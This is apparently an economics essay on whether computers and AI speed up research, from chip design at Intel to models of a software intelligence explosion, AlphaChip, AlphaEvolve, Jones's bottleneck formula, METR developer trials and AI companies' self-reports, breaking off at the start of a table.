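Only part of this saving came from computers. The improvements included better software for positioning and wiring circuits, engineers who could handle several stages of the work themselves, and the reuse of blocks from earlier chips, which doesn't require a faster computer. Without these improvements, few companies would have paid $342 million to design a chip for a handheld device. They would have made a simpler one, so the benefit was a better chip more than a saving of $327 million.

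The estimate also rests on little data. ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2009) still included a chart of these savings, which companies often showed in presentations. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011) reported complaints at an industry conference that the chart depended on one company's figures for a single design.

In 2001, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors called the cost of design the greatest threat to further progress, even though design tools had improved. The number of transistors on a chip was growing faster than engineers' ability to use them well. Yet companies had invested far more in manufacturing technology than in design technology. That would be surprising if design limited progress, although each company may have hoped that others would pay for the tools.

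### Indispensable tools and faster progress

Intel can't work without electricity, but doubling the supply to its offices wouldn't speed up its work. Yudkowsky's thought experiment helps to show whether the same is true of computers. Taking away ten years of progress in computers tests how much Intel depends on the computers it has, and adding ten years tests whether better ones would speed up its work.

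We can use the cost-share rule to give rough answers to both questions. At one doubling every 18 months, computers improve about a hundredfold in ten years. If the pace of Moore's law is proportional to how much research chip makers get done, its doubling time would change as follows.

| Computing's share of research spending | Doubling time with computers ten years older | Doubling time with computers ten years newer |
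|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 19 months | 17 months |
| 3% | 21 months | 16 months |
| 10% | 29 months | 11 months |
| 3%, if nothing else can replace computing | 71 months | 17 months |

Yudkowsky's guess therefore implies that computing's share was just over 1%. In the last row, going back to old computers would be disastrous, but new ones barely help because computing already takes up so little of the budget. So the commenters could be right that Intel couldn't manage with old machines, and Yudkowsky could still be right about new ones.

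We can estimate Intel's real share only roughly. If a server costs $10,000 and lasts four years, the 64,000 design servers of 2009 would have cost $160 million a year, or about 3% of the nearly $6 billion Intel spent on research and development. If 80% of its servers were still used for design in 2025, they would have cost about $930 million a year on the same assumptions, or 6% of the $16.5 billion it spent on research and development in 2024. Including software licences, electricity and buildings would raise both shares, perhaps by a lot, since Krishnapura and colleagues said in 2009 that hardware was a small part of a server's total cost. Adding factory spending to the research and development totals would lower them.

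On these figures, newer computers would have helped more than Yudkowsky guessed, but far less than a very strong loop requires. A rising share would also suggest that Intel keeps finding new uses for computing. Intel says in *Increasing EDA Performance and Throughput* that newer servers allow faster chip design, but it has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells servers.

Krishnapura and colleagues at Intel ran the software that corrects mask patterns on four generations of servers. Thirty servers of a type tested in 2006 finished in 11 minutes 41 seconds, and six of the newest finished in 10 minutes 25 seconds. The old machines could do the work, as Yudkowsky expected, but Intel needed five times as many of them and about four times as much electricity.

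That was the effect of less than three years' progress. With computers a hundred times slower, Intel would have needed 6.4 million servers to replace its 64,000. At 200 watts each, they would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, nearly ten times the capacity of all Intel's data centres in 2025. This would have been a major expense, so Intel would probably have run fewer simulations and accepted larger safety margins, as Harris predicted.

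Harris's doubts about clusters have also held up badly. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that single-processor speeds fell off their trend in 2004, while transistor density stayed on track. If Intel had depended on ever faster single processors, Moore's law should have slowed soon afterwards. Engineers evidently learned to spread much of the work over many processors, and Harris expected Intel to manage this for another ten years or so.

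Douglas Engelbart's laboratory may be the closest anyone has come to working with the computers of the future. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, long before most offices had them. According to Hanson in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), these tools did not seem to make the team dramatically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

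Hanson doubts that even a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of users. His example is less useful for judging Intel, because Engelbart had better software than his contemporaries, not chips a hundred times faster, and his team wasn't trying to make chips.

### AI that designs chips

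Many design problems have far too many possible answers for a computer to check them all, so engineers use methods that find a good answer without proving it is the best. AI may find a better one.

In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a program, later named AlphaChip, that decides where to put the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory. It places them one at a time, receives a score for the finished layout, and learns from the scores of many attempts. The team reported that in under six hours the program produced layouts at least as good as those that human experts took months to make. Google has used it in designing several generations of its AI chips.

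Other specialists doubted the comparison. In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt Google's AlphaChip method and found that commercial software and an older search technique often did better. Google's researchers objected that Kahng's team had skipped training AlphaChip on other chips first and had used much less computing power. Outsiders could not repeat Google's original test to settle the matter because Google kept its chip designs secret. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper and let it stand, with an addendum, in 2024.

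Google's use of AlphaChip is some evidence that the tool works, but doesn't show that new chips arrive much sooner. Positioning the blocks is only one part of physical design. Saving a month on a two-year project would shorten it by about 4%.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has improved more steps in the loop. A language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the system builds on the best ones. It found a way to remove unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit for a future Google AI chip. It also improved the scheduling of Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of their computing power. Finally, it made one step in training the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

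AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, so this is a feedback loop, but so far a weak one. If each generation of models cut the next one's training time by 1%, halving the training time would take about 69 generations. Speed may be the more important difference from AlphaChip, because Google can use a better program as soon as it passes its tests but has to wait for the next chip to use a better circuit.

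### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky's deliberately unrealistic story about engineers who are themselves software has a short mathematical version. Let s be the speed of computers and y the amount of time that researchers have spent working, as they experience it. Moore's law then says

s = e^y

if we measure time in units of about 26 months, in which computers that double every 18 months become e (about 2.7) times faster.

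Human researchers experience time at the same rate as everyone else, so y equals calendar time t and computers improve exponentially. History therefore can't tell us whether Moore's law depends on calendar time or on researchers' working time, because the two have always been the same. Yudkowsky thinks it depends on the researchers. Once they run on the chips, they gain experience in proportion to the chips' speed:

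dy/dt = s = e^y

Dividing both sides by e^y and integrating gives e^(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant. Therefore

y = −ln(C − t) and s = 1/(C − t)

As t approaches C, the speed goes to infinity. If the speed starts at 1, C is one unit of time, or 26 months. The engineers double their speed in 13 months, double it again in six and a half, and so on. The simpler version takes longer, 36 months (18 + 9 + 4.5 + …), because the engineers get faster chips only at the end of each doubling.

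Yudkowsky put a similar point to Kurzweil in person in 2001. He asked why Kurzweil's chart showed computers improving at the same exponential rate even after a $1,000 machine had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that Moore's law would continue because of superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky replies that if human engineers could sustain that rate, much faster engineers should exceed it. The rate would stay the same only if the problems happened to become harder exactly as fast as the engineers improved.

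### What the model leaves out

The same equations lead to infinite speed even when the loop is very weak. Suppose the engineers are human again and better computers multiply their pace by only s^0.03, as they would with a 3% cost share. The equation becomes dy/dt = e^(0.03y), which reaches infinity after 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33 units of time. That is 72 years instead of 26 months. Since the equations predict infinite speed from any loop, they must leave out something important.

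The standard growth models Hanson had in mind normally include the number of workers, their factories and equipment, and some allowance for ideas getting harder to find. He also thought Yudkowsky was using "recursive" sometimes to mean accelerating growth and sometimes to mean any loop of mutual improvement, whether or not it accelerates.

Bloom and colleagues' figures suggest that research productivity in chips falls by about 0.2% for each 1% gain in density, even with whatever help computers gave. A fixed number of human engineers would then make progress more and more slowly, with no explosion after 72 years or ever. But if the engineers and all their equipment ran on the chips, each 1% gain in speed would add 1% to their research effort. This decline in productivity would cancel only about a fifth of that gain, so progress would still accelerate. Much therefore depends on which tasks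 the chips can't speed up, a question addressed in later models of automated research.

Manufacturing is one such task. According to ITRS, making a chip in 2001 took weeks, after months or years of design and verification. For engineers who think 64 times faster than people, an eight-week wait would feel like almost ten years. The fast robots in Yudkowsky's story could move silicon wafers between machines more quickly, but some chemical steps would take as long as before.

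The model also leaves out the physical limits that Yudkowsky accepts. For example, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a computer's power supply limits how many bits it can erase per second. He believes the ultimate limits are very high, but that progress might slow well before reaching them. If it does, his method still works, with a different curve in place of e^y.

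## How far automating research tasks could raise the pace

Better computers at Intel, as elsewhere in research, took over more of the calculation and left most of the other work to people. A computer could fit an equation to a million measurements, but somebody still had to choose the question, design the experiment, write the program and decide what the result meant. The history of computing therefore shows what happens when a machine gets much better at a fixed set of tasks. AI may also take over tasks that computers left to people, and that history is weak evidence of how much this would help.

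In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the economist Benjamin Jones (2026) used this history to argue for modest expectations. (Charles Jones, whose growth formula appears above, is a different economist.) He said that computing per dollar had improved by a factor of about 10¹⁷ in five decades, while total factor productivity had only tripled. Both numbers look too high, but computing still improved far more than productivity if lower ones are used. Nordhaus's figures imply roughly a ten-millionfold improvement in computing per dollar between 1975 and 2006, and the Federal Reserve's imply that productivity grew by less than half between 1974 and 2016.

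Jones sees the same pattern in economics, his own field. Statistical software can analyse a million observations in seconds, a job that would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Yet he sees no sign that economists now learn about the economy ten times faster, though he admits that nobody has a good measure of progress in the field. If he is right, slow data analysis was only one of the things holding economists back, and they still lack good theories and convincing ways to tell cause from coincidence.

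### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 50 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 50 days shrink to 5, so the project takes 55 days and research runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the AI needed no time at all, the project would still take 50 days, so research could never run more than twice as fast.

In general,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

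where s is the share of the time that goes to the faster tasks and k is how many times faster they become. If those tasks take no time at all, the speed-up is 1/(1 − s). Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer.

| Share of research time affected | Speed-up if those tasks run 10 times faster | Speed-up if they take no time |
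|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

Automating the last few tasks raises the maximum speedup most. Raising the automated share of the work from 50% to 60% increases the maximum from 2 times to 2.5 times, while raising it from 90% to 95% increases the maximum from 10 times to 20 times. Two people who agree about how clever AI will become can therefore disagree greatly about its effect on research if one expects it to do half the work and the other expects it to do nearly all.

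New tools can create work for people as well as take it over. The economist Bronwyn Hall, commenting on Jones's research, gives the example of particle physics, where computers transformed important parts of the work but people still do a large share of the tasks that matter. When a detector records far more collisions, people have to decide which ones to look for.

### When researchers can change the mix of tasks

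Researchers can often do more of the tasks that have become quick and less of those that are still slow, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same amount of each task. A chemist who can simulate molecules almost instantly might screen a million of them on a computer and make only the best ten, instead of making a hundred in the laboratory.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives a formula that allows for this:

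speed-up = [1 − s(1 − k^(−b))]^(−1/b)

Here s is a share of research spending rather than time, and k is how many times more productive the money spent on those tasks becomes. The new number, b, describes the strength of the bottlenecks. At b = 1 researchers can't change the mix of tasks at all, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As b gets smaller, they can change the mix more easily. The table shows the results when AI improves the tasks that take up half of all spending. Jones considers only cases where b is above zero, but the formula also covers easier substitution.

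| Can researchers use the cheaper tasks in place of others? | b | Speed-up if tasks become 10 times more productive | Speed-up at 1,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| With difficulty | ½ | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Moderately, so that spending shares stay constant | Almost 0 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| Easily | −1 | 5.5 | 500 | None |

Depending on b, a tenfold improvement speeds up research by a factor of 1.8 to 5.5, and a thousandfold improvement by a factor of 2 to 500. A small error in estimating b from modest improvements can therefore lead to a very large error in predicting how much very capable AI would speed up research.

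Jones usually assumes that b is ½. In 2019 he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor studied teams in hundreds of fields of science and invention, and their estimate for the median field was close to ½. But they looked at how the abilities of different team members combine, which may be a poor guide to how easily a machine can replace a person.

He also suggests judging a field by how much damage a single mistake does. A student who gets 2% of an exam wrong has still done very well, but a rocket with 2% of its parts faulty may never fly. Bottlenecks are strong when one failed task ruins the whole project, because doing better at the other tasks can't make up for it. In that case, a verification step that catches AI's mistakes could matter more than a cleverer AI.

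### Better machines or more automated tasks

To predict AI's effect on a field, Jones argues, we need to know three things:

- the share of research tasks that AI can do
- how productive it is at those tasks compared with people
- how strong the bottlenecks are

His model covers every kind of research machine, including microscopes and particle accelerators. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress it can. It uses a machine for a task only if the machine gets more done for the money than a person would.

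Researchers' pay is about two-thirds of research spending in official figures, so Jones treats the other third as spending on machines, although it also includes buildings and materials. In some examples, he also assumes that machines already do half of all research tasks. With b at ½, he gets the following results.

| What changes | How much faster research becomes |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do | 2.25 times |
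| The same, but only for the half of those tasks that AI can do | 1.44 times |
| Machines take over every human task, but are no better at them than at their present tasks | 2.25 times |
| Infinitely productive machines take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| Infinitely productive machines take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

The figure of 225 is an upper limit and is sensitive to its assumptions. It assumes that telescopes, laboratory buildings and everything else that isn't human become infinitely productive too. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, the same formula gives about 18. If researchers can't change the mix of tasks at all, it gives 15 even when every machine improves.

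According to Jones, AI would have to take over about half of the research tasks that people do now before research could become ten times faster. If it took over 60% of them, machines would have to become about 100 times more productive, but if it took over 80%, ten times would be enough. Jones applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" predicted by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. If more than half of human research tasks can't happen inside a computer, even an unlimited number of such geniuses would not make research ten times faster.

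How much automation speeds up research depends on the field. In drug design, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein far faster and more cheaply than laboratory methods. But to develop a cancer drug, researchers also have to find the mutation that drives the cancer, understand how the cell changes the protein after making it, find a compound that blocks the protein without serious side effects, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. If working out shapes took 5% of the budget, making it free would speed up the whole search by about 11% with b at ½, or 5% if the mix of tasks can't change. Jones does not expect AlphaFold to make drug discovery ten times faster, even though it won its developers a Nobel Prize.

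In pure mathematics or software design, by contrast, nearly all the work is thinking, so AI might eventually take over almost every task. Jones expects much larger gains there than in drug development or particle physics. A country's total progress depends on both kinds of field, and he warns that the economy has a second set of bottlenecks. People need housing and medical care however good software becomes, so if construction and medical care improve slowly, they will hold down overall growth.

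These speed-ups are only the initial effect of an improvement. If φ in the idea production function is below 1, growth then gradually slows toward its earlier rate, as it does after any one-time gain.

Still, a modest acceleration would matter a great deal if it lasted. Over 150 years, productivity grows about 15-fold at 1.8% a year and nearly 50-fold at 2.6% a year, a rate about 1.44 times as high.

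### Deep learning as research equipment

Jones had to assume how important machines are in AI-assisted research. Besiroglu and colleagues tried to measure it, using 151 image-recognition programs published between 2012 and 2021. Each program was tested on one of two standard tasks: naming the main object in a photograph or finding all the objects in a scene.

They compared each program's score with those of the earlier programs that researchers in the field used as a baseline. They measured improvement roughly by the change in the ratio of right answers to mistakes. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, that ratio rises from four to nine, so the program has become 2.25 times better. They then estimated how much computing each program had used. To measure the skill of the research team, they trained a neural network on about 49,000 papers to predict from the authors' records where a paper would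 appear and how often other scientists would cite it.

Among programs from the same year, 1% more computing was associated with about 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more skill with about 0.28% to 0.30%. By the cost-share rule, a laboratory with these returns should spend a little over a third of its budget on computing. Across all versions of the calculation, computing's share ranges from 29% to 44%, while equipment's share is less than 20% in most American science and engineering.

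Besiroglu and colleagues then put the result into a growth model. They calculate that if research in general came to depend on computing as heavily as image recognition does, American productivity would grow by 2.1% to 2.4% a year in the long run, nearly double the 1.2% average between 1948 and 2021. In this model, the gain comes from giving each scientist more computers, so AI doesn't have to replace anyone.

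The estimate depends heavily on how they combine the numbers. For the contribution of scientists, they used an exponent of 0.4 from earlier research instead of the 0.28 to 0.30 they had found themselves. With both of their own exponents, the same formula gives long-run growth of only about 1.2% to 1.5%. The estimate also varies with the test used. The programs that named the main object imply growth of 1.6% to 1.8%, while those that found every object imply 3.1% to 3.9%, based on only 40 programs.

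Image recognition may also be unusually favourable to computing. Researchers had millions of labelled photographs, whereas a biologist may need months to determine the structure of one protein. A larger program may also score higher without containing a new idea that other researchers can build on.

Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated how easily computing replaces scientists, and their result was close to the case where spending shares stay constant. That implies much weaker bottlenecks than Jones assumes. Both could be right, since a team that works on image recognition can train a larger network instead of inventing a cleverer one, but a drug company can't replace a clinical trial with a larger computer.

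### When progress keeps accelerating

So far, AI has sped up research, but that faster research has not made AI better. If AI systems also do the research that improves AI, each improvement adds to the research effort behind the next one. But later improvements are usually harder to find, so the pace of improvement may still slow.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the two forces with a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI needs half as much computing to run, so the same computers can now run two AI researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the next doubling takes:

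- **Progress slows down.** The next doubling takes six papers, which two AI researchers need three months to write. The one after that takes 18 papers, or four and a half months' work for four of them.
- **Progress speeds up.** The next doubling takes only three papers, or a month and a half. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and by the eighth month the number of AI researchers would in theory be infinite.

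Both versions have diminishing returns, because each doubling takes more papers than the last. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

Eth and Davidson express this as r, the number of times performance doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of research more than doubles performance, and progress accelerates by itself once AI does all the research. In the notation of the idea production function, r equals λ/(1 − φ), so this is the same as the earlier condition that λ + φ must exceed 1.

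Suppose the first doubling of AI performance takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although each doubling takes longer than the last, AI still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days, about a week and less than five days.

To estimate r from history, researchers compare how fast a technology improved with how fast the research behind it grew.

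| Technology | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Software for planning problems (linear programming) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (probably 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Software for solving logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | About 5 |
| Computer hardware over a longer period | About 7 |

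The hardware estimates come from an earlier report by Davidson, and Eth and Davidson think they may be somewhat too high. But the chip industry's record implies a similar value of r, about 5, because transistor density grew by about 35% a year while research effort on chips grew by about 7%.

Even if r for hardware has been far above 1, better chips added too little to the research behind the next ones for progress to become explosive. If computing makes up 3% of a chip maker's research spending, 1% better computers add only about 0.03% to its research effort. Multiplying this by an r of 5 gives the strength of the whole loop, 0.15, which would have to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate by itself. That would require 1% better computers to add more than 0.2% to research effort, which is why the share of the work that machines do matters so much. The engineers Yudkowsky imagined in 2008 exceed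 this threshold by assumption, because they run on their own chips.

New chips also need factories, which take years to build. Better software can run on existing computers straight away, so Eth and Davidson concentrate on software. They put r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. This is higher than the estimate for image recognition because they also count new abilities and improvements that companies make after a system's initial training. Much of the case that r is well above 1 rests on these additions, which are guesses.

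### Experiments need computers too

AI systems that do research need computers to test their ideas as well as to run on. The computing available for experiments grew enormously during the years these estimates are based on. If Hanson was right that better hardware leads to better algorithms, some of the progress that Eth and Davidson attribute to researchers came from better hardware.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its products. An AI company that suddenly had a million automated researchers would not have a million times as many computers. Suppose experiments account for half of research effort and the computing for them is fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers would then raise research effort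 by only 41%, and progress would keep accelerating only if r were above 2, instead of above 1.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same machines. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. Automated researchers might run fewer badly designed experiments, or stop an experiment as soon as its result was clear. They could also work on things that need little computing, such as writing better instructions for an existing model.

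The argument that experiments will need less computing power is strongest if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. If they need tests nearly as large as the most advanced systems, and those systems keep growing, the savings in computing power disappear. Researchers may also have relied on easy discoveries at each new scale of computing, and fixed hardware would offer no new scales. Eth and Davidson accept much of this and lower their estimate of r to about 0.5 to 2 if the amount of hardware stays fixed. That range includes both a runaway acceleration and a gradual slowdown.

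There is little direct evidence on how easily AI companies can replace experimental computing with researchers' work. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attempt to measure this and call its results inconclusive. They suggest that a company could randomly vary how much computing and how much researcher time each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper way would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

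Companies may also need months to train each new system, however quickly AI researchers think of improvements. But if software becomes 30 times more efficient, a company could use a factor of 3 to shorten training and the remaining factor of 10 to make the system more capable. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training times to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it.

### How strong the loop is now

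Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI can already speed up its own progress without more people or computers. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It doesn't require AI to do all the research. Full automation wouldn't guarantee it either, contrary to what I. J. Good assumed, because the difficulty of finding improvements could grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

An acceleration could also be temporary. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as efficient. After these improvements, progress would depend on parts of the work where AI helps less. The acceleration could also be narrow. An AI might keep getting better at improving algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change worked, but improve much more slowly at other jobs.

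To measure the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers:

- **The return to research**, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Software became about three times as efficient each year. The number of researchers and the amount of computing for experiments also roughly tripled, so the return is about 1.
- **The effect of better software on AI's abilities.** They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Each extra point takes software that is roughly 15% more efficient.
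- **The effect of AI's abilities on research.** This is how much each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research.

With these values, each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. Using the gains engineers report, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has made research about 9% more productive since companies began using AI coding agents. The loop is therefore about 60% as strong as it would need to be.

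The return of about 1 is at the bottom of the 1-to-4 range that Eth and Davidson considered likely for software. It is low partly because Cunningham and colleagues count computing for experiments as part of research effort, so they don't credit researchers with what the machines contributed.

Their conclusion is sensitive to how fast software has been improving. The threefold figure covers only initial training, and they also list an estimate of tenfold a year for AI software as a whole. At that rate, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough. But in July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of it is producing less than the calculation assumes,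 which would raise the threshold.

AI companies could settle much of this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending to run AI researchers. Their best estimate is that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration. But the 9% figure is an average over a period in which the effect was growing, and they don't rule out that progress will reach that point in the near future.

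## How much AI has sped up research so far

Cunningham and colleagues had to rely partly on engineers' own reports of how AI affects their work, which can be badly wrong. Other researchers have counted code and papers, run experiments on programmers, and asked scientists to grade papers that AI wrote. Their results range from a slowdown of about a fifth to an eightfold increase, largely because the studies measured different things.

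The highest estimates of how much AI has sped up research are for activity, such as lines of code written or papers published. Finished output is something other people can use, such as a program they install or a protein structure they work from. The rate of progress, which the idea production function describes, is how fast a field's knowledge or its best systems improve. A programmer who writes five times as much code may finish only one extra program a year, and that program may contain no new ideas.

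### Scientists who use AI

The largest study of AI in science, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't, receive 4.84 times as many citations, and become project leaders 1.37 years earlier. If the paper and citation figures are both totals per scientist, their papers get about 1.6 times as many citations each.

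University computers raised the number of papers by only 10% to 15%. But that estimate came from following the same subjects over time, while the AI figures compare different people. A scientist with a large grant, good data and several doctoral students is probably more likely to try AI, and would publish more than average even without it. AI's own effect is therefore probably much smaller than threefold.

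The same study found that AI research covers a narrower range of topics. It clusters in areas with plenty of data and prompts less follow-on work, so AI seems to be automating established fields more than opening new ones. Individual scientists can gain a lot from this while science as a whole gains less. Ten teams racing to the same result, for example, may publish ten papers but make only one discovery. In the idea production function, more crowding of this kind would mean a lower λ.

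*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI to more novel papers as well as more citations. This is consistent with AI narrowing research overall, because each paper can be novel even if the papers together cover less ground. For example, a hundred teams could each apply a neural network to a different protein while nobody studies the questions with little data. The link also depends on how scientists use AI. Papers that adapt AI to their own field's problems score highly on both new subject matter and citations.

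Neither study can fully separate users of AI from non-users. A chemist who asks a chatbot to check her code or tidy her draft may leave no trace of it in the published paper, so she would count as a non-user.

### Protein structures and proofs

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has been studied more closely than most scientific AI. In the regular contest for predicting protein structures, a score of 90 out of 100 is roughly the quality of a laboratory measurement. Programs rarely scored above 90 until AlphaFold2 did so for most of the proteins. That was a large advance in one task, but the scores don't measure AlphaFold's effect on experimental biology, because biologists still need experiments to see how a protein moves, what binds to it and whether the prediction was right.

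*AlphaFold two years on* (2024), by Google DeepMind researchers, reports that up to January 2023, about 850 entries in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures that laboratories have determined, belonged to papers that had used AlphaFold. More than 60% of these entries came from cryo-electron microscopy, in which biologists freeze proteins and combine many images of them. So experimenters were using the predictions in their work rather than simply giving up experiments.

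The 850 structures are finished output, but biologists would have solved some of them without AlphaFold, perhaps more slowly, so the count doesn't measure how much AlphaFold added. Estimating the gain would require comparing similar proteins or laboratories that benefited from AlphaFold to different degrees, as Aldighieri and Malpassi compared subjects that did more or less calculation.

*The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) examines whether AlphaFold led structural biologists to work more with computer scientists. There was no clear effect in 2020, and the estimated effect shrank between 2022 and 2024. This is probably because better tutorials and a web version made AlphaFold easier to use, so biologists no longer needed a specialist's help. Early computers probably went through a similar change as programming got easier.

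Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, so AI could affect their finished output sooner. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of points, lines and shapes. Other mathematicians can check a disproof line by line without trusting the company or the model, and the claim's credibility depends on those checks. Even if confirmed, the result would be one solved problem, which isn't enough to show how much faster mathematics as a whole is advancing.

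### A trial that programmers no longer want to join

Researchers can randomly assign programmers to work with or without AI, which solves the problem of comparing different people. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran such a trial between February and June 2025. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers did 246 tasks on large, established projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. Most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

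In one study, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Domenic Denicola, who took part, gives a margin of error from 2% to 40%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. Its results, as Philipp Dubach summarizes them, cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

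- **Developers from the first trial** took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more.
- **New recruits** took 4% less time, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more.

Neither result rules out a slowdown. But METR (2026) considers the data unreliable, because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. People are most likely to hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most, so the trial probably underestimates the gain. METR also lowered the pay and had trouble timing developers who ran several AI agents at once. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors.)

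In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR says AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its own data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. The first trial is still good evidence about experienced developers using early-2025 tools on code they knew well. Few researchers fit that description, since much scientific programming consists of short scripts written once.

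### More code than software

By 2025, AI was already writing a lot of the world's code. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions, which are small blocks of code. They applied it to more than 30 million changes by 170,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of new functions in the United States in Python, a language scientists use heavily.

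In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how much of this code becomes software that people use. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers, with records of when each used AI, and compared those who took up a new kind of tool with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, raised the number of code changes by 40%. The total gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work by themselves.

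The gains shrank at each later stage. Developers who made 180% more changes worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that others can install. On average, each release therefore took more than twice as many changes as before. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total app use.

App use is a harsh test because people have limited time for their phones, and a better app may just replace another one. A release can also contain more improvements than it used to, but larger releases seem unlikely to explain the whole difference between 180% and 30%.

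Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the work people still do, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. They estimate that if AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to human effort, developers use only 0.25% more of it relative to human effort. This corresponds to a b of 0.75 in Jones's formula for bottlenecks, compared with the 0.5 he usually assumes. With that value, if AI did half the work, measured by cost, making it infinitely productive would raise output only about 2.5-fold.

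*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes one of these bottlenecks at a company with a "2x" mandate for its developers. Developers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before it joins the shared code. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, and AI came to write about 90% of them. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

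The company coped by accepting more changes without human review. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Since the total number of changes had tripled, the number that no person reviewed must have grown roughly ninefold.

AI-written code changes were about 56% larger than others but as likely to get into the product. They took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance. The company's figures measure how fast it changed its code, not whether customers got a better product.

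### What the AI companies report about themselves

AI companies use their own systems more heavily than almost anyone else. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which describes how much of its work Claude does. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* in September. Later that month Anthropic released an index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, of how far it had automated its research. The table gives the main figures.

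| Company | What it measured | Result |
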